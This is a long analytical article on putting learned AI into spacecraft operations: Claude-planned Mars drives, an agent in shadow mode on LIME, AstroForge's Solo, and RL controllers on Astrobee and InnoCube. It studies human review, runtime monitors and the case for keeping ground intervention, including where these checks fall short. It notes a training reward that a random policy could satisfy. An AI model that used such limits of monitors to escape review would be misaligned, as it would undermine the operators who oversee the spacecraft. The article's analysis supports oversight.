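If $p = 0.1$, $m_1 = 0.1$, $m_2 = 0.2$ and $m_3 = 0.1$, the probability is one in 5,000. But a danger that one check misses may be of a kind that the others also tend to miss. If $m_2$ and $m_3$ are both 0.9 for such dangers, the probability rises to about one in 120.

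Loose sand is a danger of this kind. When Perseverance began to climb out of Jezero Crater, human planners expected an easy drive up a slope called Summerland Trail. The slope was moderate, and the ground looked like terrain rovers had crossed before. But the wheels got very little grip, and many drives stopped early. The planners eventually got the rover up by moving to a rockier side of the hill and sometimes driving backwards or across the slope.

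AutoNav's map would not have revealed this problem. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) notes that planning from the shape of the terrain does not fully capture effects such as slip. The study trains a model on data from about 500 Martian days of driving to estimate how easily a rover can cross a piece of ground. Such a model could improve the checks, but it would be another learned component for engineers to validate.

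Perseverance can detect slip once it begins. It compares successive images to measure how far it has actually moved, and stops if it is slipping too much. At Summerland Trail, the mission lost time but not the rover. An earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

People can also weaken the onboard check, sometimes for good reasons. In late 2024 Perseverance crossed ground so featureless that it often could not measure its own movement, and two drives stopped early. For the next drive, the planners disabled the usual response to such failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew that the ground was firm and that the rover should be able to free itself even if its wheels turned for 20 metres without moving it forward. The decision seems sensible, but it depended on people who understood both the rover and the terrain.

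### Keeping reviewers attentive

Anthropic reports that the engineers expect Claude to halve the time needed to plan a route. Some of that time may be saved through less careful review. A planner has to examine the ground closely to draw a route but can approve a plausible one after a quick look, and people often over-rely on a system that is usually right. A mission could measure this by occasionally giving its reviewers a route with a known flaw and recording how often they find the flaw.

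Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the rover's robotic operations team between September 2024 and December 2025, shrinking it by 53%. They also report that, because of budget cuts, the mission could replace only 40% of those who left. The smaller team is under considerable pressure to save time, which gives it more reason to use Claude but also makes it harder to find time to check Claude's routes.

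NASA officials praised the care behind the drives but did not promise that people would review every future plan. In JPL's January 2026 announcement, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, called the drives an example of "applying new technology carefully and responsibly in real operations". Vandi Verma, a roboticist at JPL, looked forward to drives of a kilometre or more "while minimizing operator workload". Matt Wallace, manager of JPL's exploration systems office, imagined intelligent systems on board rovers, helicopters and drones as well as on the ground. Verma's and Wallace's hopes suggest that people will review each drive less, or that onboard systems will make decisions nobody on Earth can review in time.

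Longer drives would also make review harder. The correction Anthropic describes came from ground-level photographs, which show terrain near the rover much better than terrain a kilometre away. For the far end of a long route, reviewers might have only the orbital images Claude had already used.

NASA does not appear to have announced another drive planned this way. In October 2026, when Perseverance broke the distance record for driving on another world, NASA gave much of the credit to AutoNav. Verma wrote that the team was also exploring generative models that would propose ways to steer AutoNav, while conventional software would still choose the exact path.

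### Using a language model to explain a planner

In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) instead use a conventional planner to choose the route and a language model to explain it. The team, from Stanford University, NASA and elsewhere, tested this on a simulated rover similar to VIPER, which NASA designed to look for ice near the Moon's south pole. The simulated rover had 24 hours to drill at three sites, survey at least 190 metres of ground and reach its goal.

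The planner simulates many possible orders of visiting the sites and favours those with the highest total reward. The reward for each step is

$$R = R_{\text{event}} - \alpha\,\Delta t - \beta\,\tau^2 ,$$

where $R_{\text{event}}$ rewards achievements such as drilling, $\Delta t$ is the time the step takes, and $\tau$ is the share of the 24 hours already used. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the penalties for time. Anyone can read this formula, but it doesn't directly answer the questions that scientists ask, such as how likely the rover is to run late.

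The language model answers questions about a plan by running the planner again. If a scientist asks why the rover shouldn't visit the sites in a different order, the model makes the planner use that order and reports the result. In one example, the original plan took 20.15 hours before any surveying detours, while the forced order took 24.45 hours and exceeded the limit. The scientist can check this counterfactual explanation because it comes from the same simulator as the plan.

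Ho and colleagues report that a second language model judged 90.9% of the answers faithful to the planner's output, compared with 26.7% when the answering model had no tools or documents. When the two models swapped roles, the share of faithful answers fell from 90.9% to 65.3%, so the result depends heavily on which model answers and which one judges.

They argue that people are more likely to trust a language model that doesn't directly influence the planner's decisions, though they did not measure trust. A false explanation could still lead scientists to reject a good route or accept a risk they had misunderstood. The error might also be harder to catch than a bad route on a map, unless the scientists compare the explanation with the planner's figures.

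### Where checking a plan stops working

Engineers have time to check a drive plan if the rover can sit safely overnight. A learned controller that acts once a second would issue 9,000 commands during a two-and-a-half-hour drive like the one on 10 December. Nobody could review those commands beforehand because the controller would choose each one during the drive. Engineers would have to test the controller itself and add a runtime monitor.

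Some fast manoeuvres can still use the approach. A network could generate a docking path hours ahead, engineers could simulate it, and a standard controller could follow it. The network would then help only with planning, since it could not react to anything unexpected during the docking.

The simulator also has to represent the place where the spacecraft will act. JPL can compare the simulator's predictions with more than 40 kilometres of Perseverance's driving, and still misjudged Summerland Trail. Anthropic suggests that the Mars drives are a first step towards probes that find their own way through the oceans beneath the ice of moons such as Europa. Such a probe would be hours from any reviewer, in water that nobody had measured. The December drives provide little evidence about whether engineers could trust its routes, because most of the checks that made Claude's routes acceptable would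 be missing.

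## Agents that run without command authority

Engineers can test a learned agent on a real spacecraft by running it in shadow mode. The agent receives live data and chooses actions, but it lacks command authority, so the spacecraft doesn't carry them out. Engineers can later compare the agent's decisions with those of the operators or conventional software in control.

*Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Whitney and Melville, 2025) describes an agent that ran without command authority on LIME, a satellite measuring about 10 by 10 by 30 centimetres. Whitney worked at the University of Florida and Melville at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). A third party owned and operated the satellite.

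### The LIME agent

The agent chooses among three actions and leaves the details to ordinary flight software:

- Drift cancels any queued tasks.
- Charge turns the solar panels towards the Sun.
- Desaturate turns the satellite to a suitable attitude and slows its reaction wheels. The wheels absorb disturbances by spinning faster, and a wheel at its top speed can't absorb any more.

Each action corresponds to a few instructions that an operator could follow. To charge, for example, the satellite picks a rotation rate, determines its attitude, finds the Sun with a sensor and turns towards it. Such a command is easy to understand, but an operator can't see why the network chose it at a given moment.

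The network's inputs are the battery's charge, the wheel speeds, and the satellite's attitude, rate of turn, position and velocity. Attitude appears twice, as a matrix of nine numbers and as a vector of three, so the inputs total 25 numbers if there is one speed for each of three wheels. They don't include the Sun's direction, so the agent can't tell directly whether the panels are in sunlight, though it could still learn a sensible rule, such as charging whenever the battery is low.

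Whitney and Melville trained the agent in a simulator set up with LIME's mass, solar panels, wheels, power use and planned orbit. Each training run covered six months of simulated operations. The reward was the share of that time the satellite survived, so a full run earned about 1. If the battery ran out or the wheels saturated, the run ended with a reward below −1. The team then kept the version of the policy with the highest average reward.

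The simulator slowed the wheels with thrusters, but LIME has magnetorquers, coils that push against the Earth's magnetic field. The team could not get magnetorquers to work in the simulator and went ahead without them, reasoning that the agent picks general actions that don't depend on particular hardware. This is only partly right, because magnetorquers usually take much longer than thrusters to slow the wheels, so an agent trained with thrusters may start slowing them too late.

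### Six phases of building trust

Whitney and Melville propose introducing an agent in six phases:

| Phase | Work | Status on LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train and test the agent in a simulator | Demonstrated |
| 2 | Explain its behaviour in terms that operators understand | Demonstrated |
| 3 | Test it on an engineering model on the ground | Demonstrated |
| 4 | Test it on the satellite | Demonstrated, in shadow mode |
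| 5 | Let it recommend actions, with a person approving each one | Future work |
| 6 | Let it act alone, within types of action that people have approved | Future work |

The team could demonstrate a phase before the agent had passed the previous one. The agent still made poor choices in the second phase, and Whitney and Melville plan to repeat the first four phases until it passes. It could run in orbit despite this because it had no command authority and ran in a container, which keeps software separate from the rest of the computer.

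The last two phases can overlap. Operators might let the agent charge the battery by itself while still approving each desaturation. But an agent that is allowed to take a type of action may still take it at the wrong time. For example, a satellite that drifts when it should be charging can run out of power, even though drift looks like the safest action to approve.

### Maps of the agent's choices

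In the second phase, Whitney and Melville varied the battery charge and the wheel speeds across their ranges instead of using an attribution method. They took the other inputs from ordinary simulation runs and recorded which action the agent chose. They plotted the results as a map, with wheel speed on the horizontal axis, battery charge on the vertical axis and a colour for each action.

A sensible agent should charge the battery when it is nearly empty and the wheels are slow, and desaturate the wheels when they are near their limit and the battery is full. In other states the right choice is less obvious, so the map is mainly a test of the extreme cases.

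The policy with the best average reward failed this test. Its choices looked inconsistent and random, even in the obvious cases. The reward probably explains why. The team trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s) .$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ is the average expected total from that situation. If the simulated satellite survives whatever the agent does, every action leads to the same total. The advantage is then zero for all three actions, so training can't favour any of them. A policy that chooses at random can still earn a nearly perfect reward.

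The team responded by making survival harder, with a smaller battery and a lower limit on wheel speed. A pattern then appeared in the map, but the agent still mostly drifted and did not change its behaviour when the inputs changed. Whitney and Melville write in their conclusions that the agent was more responsive after the harder training, which is a favourable reading, since they describe it elsewhere as unresponsive.

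The maps were useful here because the problem did not show in the average reward. An attribution method might also have shown that battery charge had little effect, but a map shows the network's actual choices, which anyone with a copy of the network can check by running it again.

Maps of the same policy can look different depending on how engineers colour them. The network gives each action a probability, and Whitney and Melville describe three ways to colour a point: draw an action at random according to these probabilities, show the most likely action, or blend the colours in proportion. Suppose a policy gives drift 40% and the other two actions 30% each, whatever the inputs. The first map would be a jumble of colours, the second would show only drift, and the third would be a single blended colour. An engineer who compared the first two might think they came from different policies.

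### What the maps miss

A map with 100 values on each axis needs only 10,000 runs of the network, but it covers a single slice of the possible inputs. Without the duplicate attitude matrix, LIME's agent has 16 inputs. Testing every combination of ten values per input would take $10^{16}$ runs, or more than 300 years at a million runs per second.

Engineers could instead draw a map for every pair of inputs, which would need only 120 maps and about 1.2 million runs. The maps would still miss many failures that depend on three inputs, such as the one that Remote Agent's planner tests missed. For example, an agent might charge correctly at low battery levels unless the satellite is both turning quickly and close to saturating a wheel. A map of battery charge and wheel speed won't show this failure if engineers draw it for a slow turn.

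Whitney and Melville's maps show average wheel saturation, which can also hide a problem. A satellite with three wheels at 60% has the same average as a satellite with one wheel at 100% and two at 40%, but only the second has a saturated wheel.

Some points on a map may also represent situations that never occur. A nearly empty battery often has a cause that affects other inputs too, such as a tumble that keeps the solar panels out of the Sun. A point that combines a nearly empty battery with ordinary values for every other input leaves out those effects. Engineers could test more realistic combinations by taking all the input values together from simulated failures, but this would cover only the failures that somebody thought to simulate.

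A map also treats each choice separately. It can show that the agent charges at 20% battery, but not whether the satellite would then have enough sunlight to recover. Engineers have to run the agent in a simulator to find out, and the answer may be wrong if the simulator is inaccurate.

### What went wrong after launch

Once LIME was in orbit, the team discovered that its software was putting telemetry in the wrong columns. The network took its inputs in a fixed order, but some columns meant for other measurements contained wheel speeds. The team also found that the telemetry and the simulator used different units for some quantities. Whitney and Melville don't say which, but, for example, confusing revolutions per minute with radians per second would change a wheel speed by a factor of nearly ten.

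Maps made by feeding numbers straight into the network can't reveal errors in the software that prepares its inputs, because they bypass that software. An attribution might correctly show that a large number in the wheel-speed column led the agent to desaturate the wheels, but somebody would still have to notice that the number was not a wheel speed.

The team replaced the column numbers with names and began attaching units to each value in the code. These ordinary software precautions would be just as important for a readable controller. The restructured code was ready but not yet on the satellite when Whitney and Melville published their study.

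The first setup also produced more data than the team could send to the ground by radio, so they removed everything except the agent's outputs. They then could not reliably match those outputs to the telemetry behind them, and they restored the most important inputs only after their data allowance grew. A choice among three actions fits in one byte, while 25 inputs at four bytes each take 100 bytes. Shadow mode therefore needs much more radio capacity than the agent's outputs alone.

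Shadow mode let the team find faults in the software around the agent that ground tests had missed, without endangering the satellite. The results don't support the claim in the study's abstract that shadow mode demonstrated the algorithm's validity in orbit, because they include no figure for how often the agent agreed with LIME's operators or how often its choices were right.

### What agreement in shadow mode shows

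Even a high rate of agreement could be misleading. Suppose LIME's operators leave it alone for 950 hours out of 1,000 and have to act in the other 50. An agent that always drifts would agree with them 95% of the time but be wrong in all 50 hours when they had to act. Engineers should therefore measure agreement separately for each kind of situation, especially those in which somebody had to act.

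Disagreement between the agent and the operators is also hard to interpret. If the agent selects charging and the operators decide to wait, the satellite waits, and nobody observes what charging would have done. The comparison therefore can't show which decision was right. Treating the operators' decisions as correct would count any improvement on them as an error.

The main weakness of shadow mode is that the operators' actions determine the agent's next input. Suppose the agent agrees with the operators on 99% of decisions, but in the other 1% it chooses to drift when it should charge. In shadow mode this mistake has no effect, because the operators charge the battery and the agent's next input shows a healthy satellite. If the agent had command authority, the mistake would leave the battery lower than it ever was during the test, and the agent might choose badly in that state too.

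If the mistakes are independent, the chance of making 100 decisions without one is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. At one decision per 90-minute orbit, the agent has a 63% chance of taking the satellite outside the tested conditions within about a week. The agent may recover easily, but the shadow test can't show whether it will. Running the test longer would not solve this, because the operators would keep the satellite away from those conditions. Replaying old telemetry to the agent, which Whitney and Melville suggest as an early test, has the same weakness.

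Shadow mode provides much better evidence about detection than about control. Detecting a fault doesn't change the spacecraft, so engineers can compare when the agent raised an alarm with when the fault began. The agent's response is harder to judge. If conventional software has already switched to a backup sensor, the agent receives data from a spacecraft that is recovering, and engineers don't learn whether the agent's plan would have worked.

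Safety monitors can also run without command authority. In a flight that AFRL (2026) announced in July, a network commanded a satellite's orientation while the safety monitors ran in shadow mode. Such a flight can test whether the monitors detect danger, but not whether the spacecraft would recover if they intervened.

Engineers can partly fill the gap by using shadow data to correct the simulator, then starting simulated runs from real situations and letting the agent control what happens next. The fifth phase, in which the agent recommends actions, would also help because the actions people approved would change the real satellite. But the agent's worst recommendations would remain untested as long as people rejected them.

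Researchers could compare people and agents more directly by having both control similar spacecraft. Whitney and Melville describe a proposed mission called DORRE, in which eight small satellites would detect and respond to events in orbit. Autonomous agents and teams of students would respond to identical scenarios, and researchers would compare the cost, speed, quality and risk of their decisions. The mission had not flown when Whitney and Melville described it.

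### AstroForge's Solo

AstroForge, a Californian company that hopes to mine asteroids, plans to try an agent called Solo in shadow mode on one spacecraft, then give it complete control of another in 2027.

According to a company statement quoted in N+'s *Compañía de Minería Espacial Lanzará su Primera Misión Autónoma en 2027*, Solo runs on top of AstroForge's existing flight software, which is deterministic and based on physics. Solo tracks the spacecraft's condition, detects abnormal behaviour, chooses a response and coordinates the systems that carry it out. Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA* reports that Solo monitors nearly 2,500 sensors. AstroForge calls Solo an intelligence model, but these statements don't specify whether it is a deep network, how the company trained it or how well it has performed in tests.

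The design is a common response to a trade-off that Shojaei describes in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026). Engineers can certify rule-based autonomy, but it is brittle, while learned autonomy is more capable but harder to verify. AstroForge would leave basic functions to conventional code and use Solo for decisions that involve several systems.

*Flight Software at AstroForge*, by Matt Gialich, who co-founded and runs the company, describes the conventional part of the system. The spacecraft DeepSpace-2 always operates in one of a fixed set of modes. If power runs very low, it switches off everything except communication, power management and temperature control. Once it has enough power, it enters a safe mode and points at the Sun. Two radiation-hardened microcontrollers can restart the main computers or shut down the propulsion system in an emergency. The company tests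 the software in simulation on every code change and on real flight hardware a couple of times a day.

These functions could protect a spacecraft from some of Solo's mistakes, but Gialich doesn't mention Solo, so it is unclear whether the conventional software can reject a dangerous command from it. Placing an agent on top of deterministic code doesn't by itself make the agent's decisions safe, because the code may carry out a bad one.

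### Plans and results

DeepSpace-2 is a 200-kilogram spacecraft that will photograph an asteroid and perhaps land on it. It is due to share a launch with IM-3, a Moon mission run by Intuitive Machines. Clubic reports that Solo will analyse data and propose decisions during DeepSpace-2's flight, while engineers keep control.

In June 2026 Aerospace America reported that AstroForge had finished assembling DeepSpace-2 and expected to launch it that year. The launch has since slipped. According to Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook*, Intuitive Machines said in November that it was aiming for March or April 2027. As of December 2026, Solo had therefore not yet flown, even in shadow mode.

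The second mission, Autonomy-1, is to carry COMPASS, an instrument from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center that measures the solar wind. Speroni (2026), in *AstroForge presenta Autonomy-1*, reports that the spacecraft will send data to Earth but receive no commands after it separates from its rocket. Engineers will be able to follow Solo's decisions but not intervene.

AstroForge claims that its planned 2027 mission will be the first to finish "without a single command from the ground" (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). A satellite that only transmits a beacon doesn't need commands either, so the value of the demonstration will depend on how many difficult decisions Solo has to make. A flight without faults would be weak evidence that Solo can handle them.

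The delay also leaves less time to learn from DeepSpace-2. Aerospace America reports that its journey to the asteroid will take three to nine months, so a launch in March or April would put its arrival between June 2027 and January 2028. Autonomy-1 could launch before engineers have seen Solo's decisions at the asteroid, or even before DeepSpace-2 leaves Earth. AstroForge does not appear to have announced whether it will hold Autonomy-1 until after DeepSpace-2's mission.

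DeepSpace-2, like LIME, will have difficulty returning enough data. Gialich expects about 1,000 bits per second at the spacecraft's greatest distance, 20 million kilometres. At that rate, if each of Solo's 2,500 readings is four bytes long, one complete set would take 80 seconds to send. The spacecraft can store far more than it can send, so engineers will have to choose which decisions to examine in full. They should include some quiet periods as well as the times when Solo raised an alarm, or they will miss the faults that Solo failed to detect.

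### The case for removing the human

AstroForge argues that spacecraft operations don't scale well, because communication time is limited, ground stations are expensive and each mission needs specialists. NASA's OSIRIS-REx asteroid mission, for example, had about a hundred operators working in eight-hour shifts, according to Clubic. A company that wanted to send dozens of cheap spacecraft to asteroids could not afford a team that size for each one.

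NASA cites congested communication networks as one reason for developing onboard navigation software. Whitney and Melville add that operators have limited attention and reaction time, and that their repetitive work grows with each new satellite.

Sometimes operators on the ground can't help a spacecraft. AstroForge lost contact with Odin in 2025, and The Space Review reported that the spacecraft might have been tumbling with its antennas pointing away from Earth. Only software on board could have stopped such a tumble. This is a good argument for autonomy, but not necessarily for a learned agent, since DeepSpace-2's conventional software will try to stop a tumble by itself.

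A company can also accept more risk with a cheap spacecraft. If removing the operators saves $C$ and losing the spacecraft costs $V$, removing them is worthwhile as long as it raises the probability of loss by less than $C/V$. AstroForge says it spent $3.5 million on Odin. If removing the operators saved $350,000, the company could accept up to ten extra losses per hundred missions. For a half-billion-dollar observatory like Swift, the same saving would justify an added risk of only 0.07%. This calculation leaves out other organisations' instruments and any danger to other spacecraft, both of which justify more caution.

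### The case for keeping a way to intervene

People are most useful when something happens that the designers didn't foresee. AstroForge's first satellite, Brokkr-1, launched in 2023 along with more than 50 others. Payload's *AstroForge Provides an Update on its Brokkr-1 Demo Mission* reports that the company needed 20 days and help from other companies to get a signal, then had trouble deploying the solar panels. An agent on board could not have searched for the satellite's signal from the ground.

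More recently, ASTRA, a robot from the California Institute of Technology, assembled part of an antenna frame in orbit without an astronaut. When the assembly ran into trouble, engineers on Earth had to diagnose the problem and send the robot a workaround, according to *Caltech’s ASTRA robot built a truss bay in orbit. What’s next?* (Popular AI, 2026).

LIME's problems would also have been much more serious on a spacecraft that couldn't receive commands. The team found the misplaced columns after launch and could write new software to correct them. On Autonomy-1, engineers might see a similar error in the telemetry but be unable to correct it.

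A deadlock like Remote Agent's would be dangerous too. Gialich says that DeepSpace-2 automatically restarts any process that exits because of an error. But a deadlocked process does not exit, so this rule would not restart it. The spacecraft would need a separate check that the process was still making progress. The microcontrollers can restart a main computer that stops sending messages, but a single stuck program might not stop the computer from sending them.

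AstroForge could get much of the benefit of autonomy and still be able to intervene. In *DeepSpace-2 Launching 2027*, it advertises that DeepSpace-2 can operate for a week or more without ground contact and can receive software updates. Autonomy-1 could fly in the same way, with a receiver that engineers would use only if the spacecraft was in danger. If they never sent a command, the flight would show just as clearly that Solo could manage alone.

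With a receiver on board, someone else might send false commands, and engineers might step in too early to learn whether Solo would have recovered. The company could reduce both risks by authenticating commands and agreeing before launch on the conditions for intervening. For a first flight with an agent untested in orbit, the chance to correct an unexpected error seems worth more than being able to claim that nobody could have helped.

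## Learned controllers given command on Astrobee and InnoCube

By the end of 2025, two small learned controllers had operated in space without anyone approving each command. One flew a robot inside the International Space Station, and the other turned a satellite in orbit. Both networks were opaque, and both teams relied on tests, limits and a safe response to failure instead of explanations.

### Training a policy for Astrobee

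Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that uses electric fans to move around the station. The US Naval Research Laboratory replaced its standard controller with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy flew the robot on 27 May 2025, and Chapin and colleagues believe this was the first time reinforcement learning had controlled a free-flying robot in space.

The policy's inputs are the robot's speed, its rate of turn and its errors in position and orientation. Its outputs are three forces and three torques, which Astrobee's existing software converts into fan commands. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units, or about 5,400 weights, because it had to fit into less than a megabyte of memory. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes the training.

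The team trained 10,000 simulated robots in parallel. For an error $e$ in position or orientation, each robot earned a reward proportional to

$$1 - \tanh(e/e_0),$$

where $e_0$ is the largest error that Astrobee's software accepts at the end of a manoeuvre. A robot at the edge of this tolerance earns about a quarter of the maximum reward, so it has good reason to get closer. A penalty on speed discourages it from rushing.

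Training began with a fixed move of half a metre and no turn. Over 22 levels, the team then varied the distance, the final orientation and the robot's mass, which is normally about nine kilograms. They varied the mass because they did not know whether the robot would carry a payload.

In 100,000 simulated trials, a policy trained without this gradual approach reached the goal less than 10% of the time, while the policy that later flew succeeded in 92%. Success meant ending within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of the goal. An 8% failure rate in simulation would be unacceptable for most spacecraft, but a slow robot inside the station can fail to complete a half-metre move without doing much harm, provided that something stops it.

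NASA requires ground tests before modified Astrobee software flies. At its Ames Research Center, an identical robot floats on air bearings over a granite table two metres square, where it can slide and turn but not rise or tilt. The policy moved this robot 30 centimetres. The robot drifted sideways and turned a little, but stayed within the tolerances. The policy also worked when the robot carried its arm, which changes the robot's mass.

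The standard controller still did better in simulation, following a straighter path and finishing closer to the goal with hardly any orientation error. The two controllers handled changes in mass about equally well, although Chapin and colleagues give robustness to such changes as the main reason to use a learned controller. The case for replacing the standard controller therefore depends on harder tasks that they have only proposed, such as moving an object of unknown mass or flying with a failed thruster.

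### Seven minutes on the space station

The team had about seven minutes for the flight and completed eight manoeuvres. The policy undocked the robot, turned it 20 degrees one way and then back, moved it half a metre and flew it to a point in front of the dock. The first docking attempt failed, and the policy then flew the robot back to that point and docked it on the second.

The undocking fell short of its half-metre target but was within tolerance. The two turns are weak evidence of precision, because the tolerance was 20 degrees and a robot that had not turned at all would have been at the limit.

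During the failed docking, the robot's position error exceeded a limit the team had set for the policy. A runtime monitor detected this and switched to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator started the second attempt, and the robot docked during a loss of signal with the ground.

Both controllers depended on the same estimate of the robot's position. If that estimate was wrong, switching controllers did not remove the fault, and the robot may have stayed safe only because the error was small or brief.

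### The cost of an unexplained failure

Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause from their data. They suspect the localisation software, which estimates the robot's position, and think the station's movement may have caused errors in its estimates. In that case, the policy may have steered correctly towards the wrong place. Alternatively, the policy may have steered badly from a correct estimate, or the fans may not have produced the force it commanded.

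Depending on the cause, engineers would correct the localisation software, retrain the policy or improve the simulator's model of the fans. Without knowing the cause, they can't tell which repair to make, and the successful second attempt doesn't show that the fault won't return.

The policy's record in simulation makes it a plausible cause of the failure. If each manoeuvre had an 8% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in eight manoeuvres would be 49%. The comparison is rough because the simulated goals included turns of up to about 80 degrees, which may have been harder than anything in the flight.

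Attributing the policy's commands to its inputs would have helped only a little. It might have shown that the position error was driving the robot sideways, but a good policy with a wrong position estimate would give the same result as a bad policy with a correct one. To tell these apart, engineers need a separate measurement of the robot's true position, for instance from a camera fixed to the station.

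Opacity makes it harder to rule out the policy as the cause of a failure. With a proportional-derivative controller, an engineer can calculate from the recorded errors what the controller should have commanded. Replaying the network shows only that it computed what its weights imply, so the engineer needs another way to judge whether a command was sensible. They could feed the recorded inputs to the standard controller and compare its commands with the network's, or start a simulation from the same state and see whether the policy docks.

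Not knowing the cause of the failure also makes the policy's failure rate harder to estimate. If the policy was at fault, it failed one of eight manoeuvres, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 47% at the 95% confidence level. If localisation was at fault, the policy succeeded in all seven manoeuvres that tested it fairly, and the upper limit falls to 35%. A cautious review board would have to assume that the policy was at fault. For docking alone, one failure in two attempts is compatible with almost any failure rate.

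### A policy for InnoCube's reaction wheels

The University of Würzburg and the Technische Universität Berlin built InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite launched on 14 January 2025. Djebko and colleagues trained a policy to turn the satellite using its three reaction wheels, and named it LeLaR, from the German for "learning attitude control". They claim to have run the first successful test in orbit of an AI-based attitude controller.

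The policy takes 39 inputs, including the last command and the current and previous values of the attitude error, rate of turn and wheel speeds. Three hidden layers of 64 units turn these into a torque for each wheel. Judging by its layer sizes, the network has about 11,000 weights, less than a hundredth of the number in the largest learned controllers that Hobbs and colleagues describe. InnoCube's 40 MHz microcontroller computes a command in 38 milliseconds and has to produce only one per second.

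The team trained the policy entirely in simulation. To prepare it for differences between simulation and flight, they varied each simulated satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15%, changed its orbit slightly and added sensor noise 20% stronger than they had measured in a vacuum chamber. A policy that works on all these satellites will probably work on the real one too, as long as the real one differs only in ways the team varied.

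Shortly after launch, the safety limits became stricter. The simulated wheels could spin at 16,400 revolutions per minute, but for the first test the real ones were limited to 1,000 on two axes and 500 on the third. The policy had not trained under these limits, so the flight software cut off any command that exceeded them.

On 30 October 2025 the policy took control during a pass over the ground station. It turned the satellite through about 150 degrees, came within one degree of the target on every axis after 114 seconds, and stayed there for the remaining four and a half minutes.

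Another new limit caused more difficulty. The spacecraft would switch the policy off if it turned faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis, which the policy might do during a large turn. An engineer could make a proportional-derivative controller gentler by changing a gain, but no single weight in the network sets its maximum speed. The team instead changed the reward and trained the policy for another billion steps, equivalent to about 32 years of flight at one command per second. The new reward included the penalty

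$$p = 5\sum_{k=1}^{3}\max(0,\,|\omega_k| - 10)^2 ,$$

where $\omega_k$ is the rate of turn about axis $k$ in degrees per second. The penalty is zero up to 10 degrees per second and then rises steeply, which leaves a margin below the limit. The team also penalised abrupt changes of command, because the policy might otherwise have learned to reduce the rate penalty by switching the wheels rapidly back and forth.

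### Wheels that ignored commands

The simulator left out some behaviors of the real wheels. After the satellite switched them on, each wheel took a random time, up to about 20 seconds, to respond. Wheels turning slowly sometimes did not respond to commands for several seconds, and the measured speed of one wheel jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute although the satellite's motion did not change.

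The retrained policy handled these problems, though they sometimes slowed the turns. On 13 December the three wheels started one after another, but the satellite still came within one degree of its target after 58 seconds. On 8 December one wheel twice did not respond to the policy's commands, and the turn took 132 seconds.

Djebko and colleagues could attribute that delay to the wheel because the telemetry contained both the commanded torque and the wheel's speed, and the speed had not changed when the policy commanded a torque. They did not need to know why the network had chosen that torque. The Astrobee team did not have the corresponding evidence, which would have been the robot's true position.

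It is less clear why the policy coped so well. It may simply respond to whatever error remains each second, as a standard controller would. It could instead be detecting the unresponsive wheel, since its inputs include enough information to do so, but this seems less likely because training never included such a failure. Engineers could check whether the policy still recovers in the simulator when the wheel-speed inputs are held constant.

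The team chose not to add the delays to the simulator and retrain the policy because they wanted to test how well it handled unexpected conditions. That was reasonable for an experiment, but an operational mission would do better to correct the simulator, since the policy may not handle the next discrepancy as well.

### Seven repeated manoeuvres

On 17 December the policy carried out seven manoeuvres, two minutes apart. The first started from where the satellite was already pointing, about 27 degrees from the target. The other six were identical turns of 120 degrees. Each time, the satellite ended within one degree of the target on every axis and stayed there for at least 15 seconds.

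The six identical turns took between 44 and 96 seconds to settle, averaging 69. In simulation, the same turns took about 37 seconds. The simulator predicted the final accuracy well but underestimated the settling time.

InnoCube's standard proportional-derivative controller came within one degree of the target in only three of the same seven manoeuvres. All seven counted as successes only when the team relaxed the tolerance to 1.8 degrees. In six more manoeuvres from different starting attitudes, the policy succeeded six times and the standard controller twice. Across both sets, with the one-degree tolerance, the policy succeeded in 13 of 13 manoeuvres and the standard controller in 5 of 13. If the manoeuvres were independent, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

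The comparison is still unfair to the standard controller, and Djebko and colleagues present it only as a reference. InnoCube's designers tuned the standard controller by hand without aiming for high performance, because the mission's strictest requirement was to point within 17 degrees. The policy was trained with a goal of one degree. It also gave more aggressive commands, while the standard controller moved the satellite more smoothly.

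The published gains suggest why the standard controller fell short. For an error of $\theta$ about the satellite's long axis, it commands a torque of

$$\tau = 0.2\,k_p\,\sin(\theta/2), \qquad k_p = 3.99\times10^{-3}\ \text{N m}.$$

At an error of one degree, the controller commands about $7\times10^{-6}$ newton metres. The smallest torque the simulated wheels can produce is $1.5\times10^{-5}$, which the controller commands only when the error reaches about 2.2 degrees. If the real wheels also ignore smaller commands, the satellite can rest anywhere within about two degrees of the target. On the other two axes the gain is five times larger, so the same calculation gives only 0.4 degrees. The flight data fit this explanation, because the largest errors were around the long axis.

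An engineer could probably close much of the gap by raising one gain or adding a term that grows while an error persists, so the results don't show that a learned controller is better than a well-tuned standard one. A likely cause and a remedy could be found from a single formula, which is an advantage of legible controllers.

InnoCube has no star tracker, so the experiments estimated its attitude by adding up the turns its gyroscopes measured. The satellite could have drifted slowly away from its true target without the drift appearing in the results, so neither controller's accuracy is an absolute measurement.

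### Why InnoCube could stop safely

A safety cage of the kind that the European handbook recommends ran alongside the policy. Its main protection was the limit on wheel speed. A satellite that starts at rest can gain only as much rotation as its wheels take up in the opposite direction, so its fastest possible turn is

$$\omega_{\max} = \frac{I_w\,\Omega_{\max}}{J} ,$$

where $I_w$ is the wheel's moment of inertia, $\Omega_{\max}$ is its maximum speed and $J$ is the satellite's moment of inertia about the same axis. The team later raised the limit on two of the wheels to 1,500 revolutions per minute, which allows about 12 degrees per second. This bound follows from the conservation of angular momentum and would hold even for a network with random weights.

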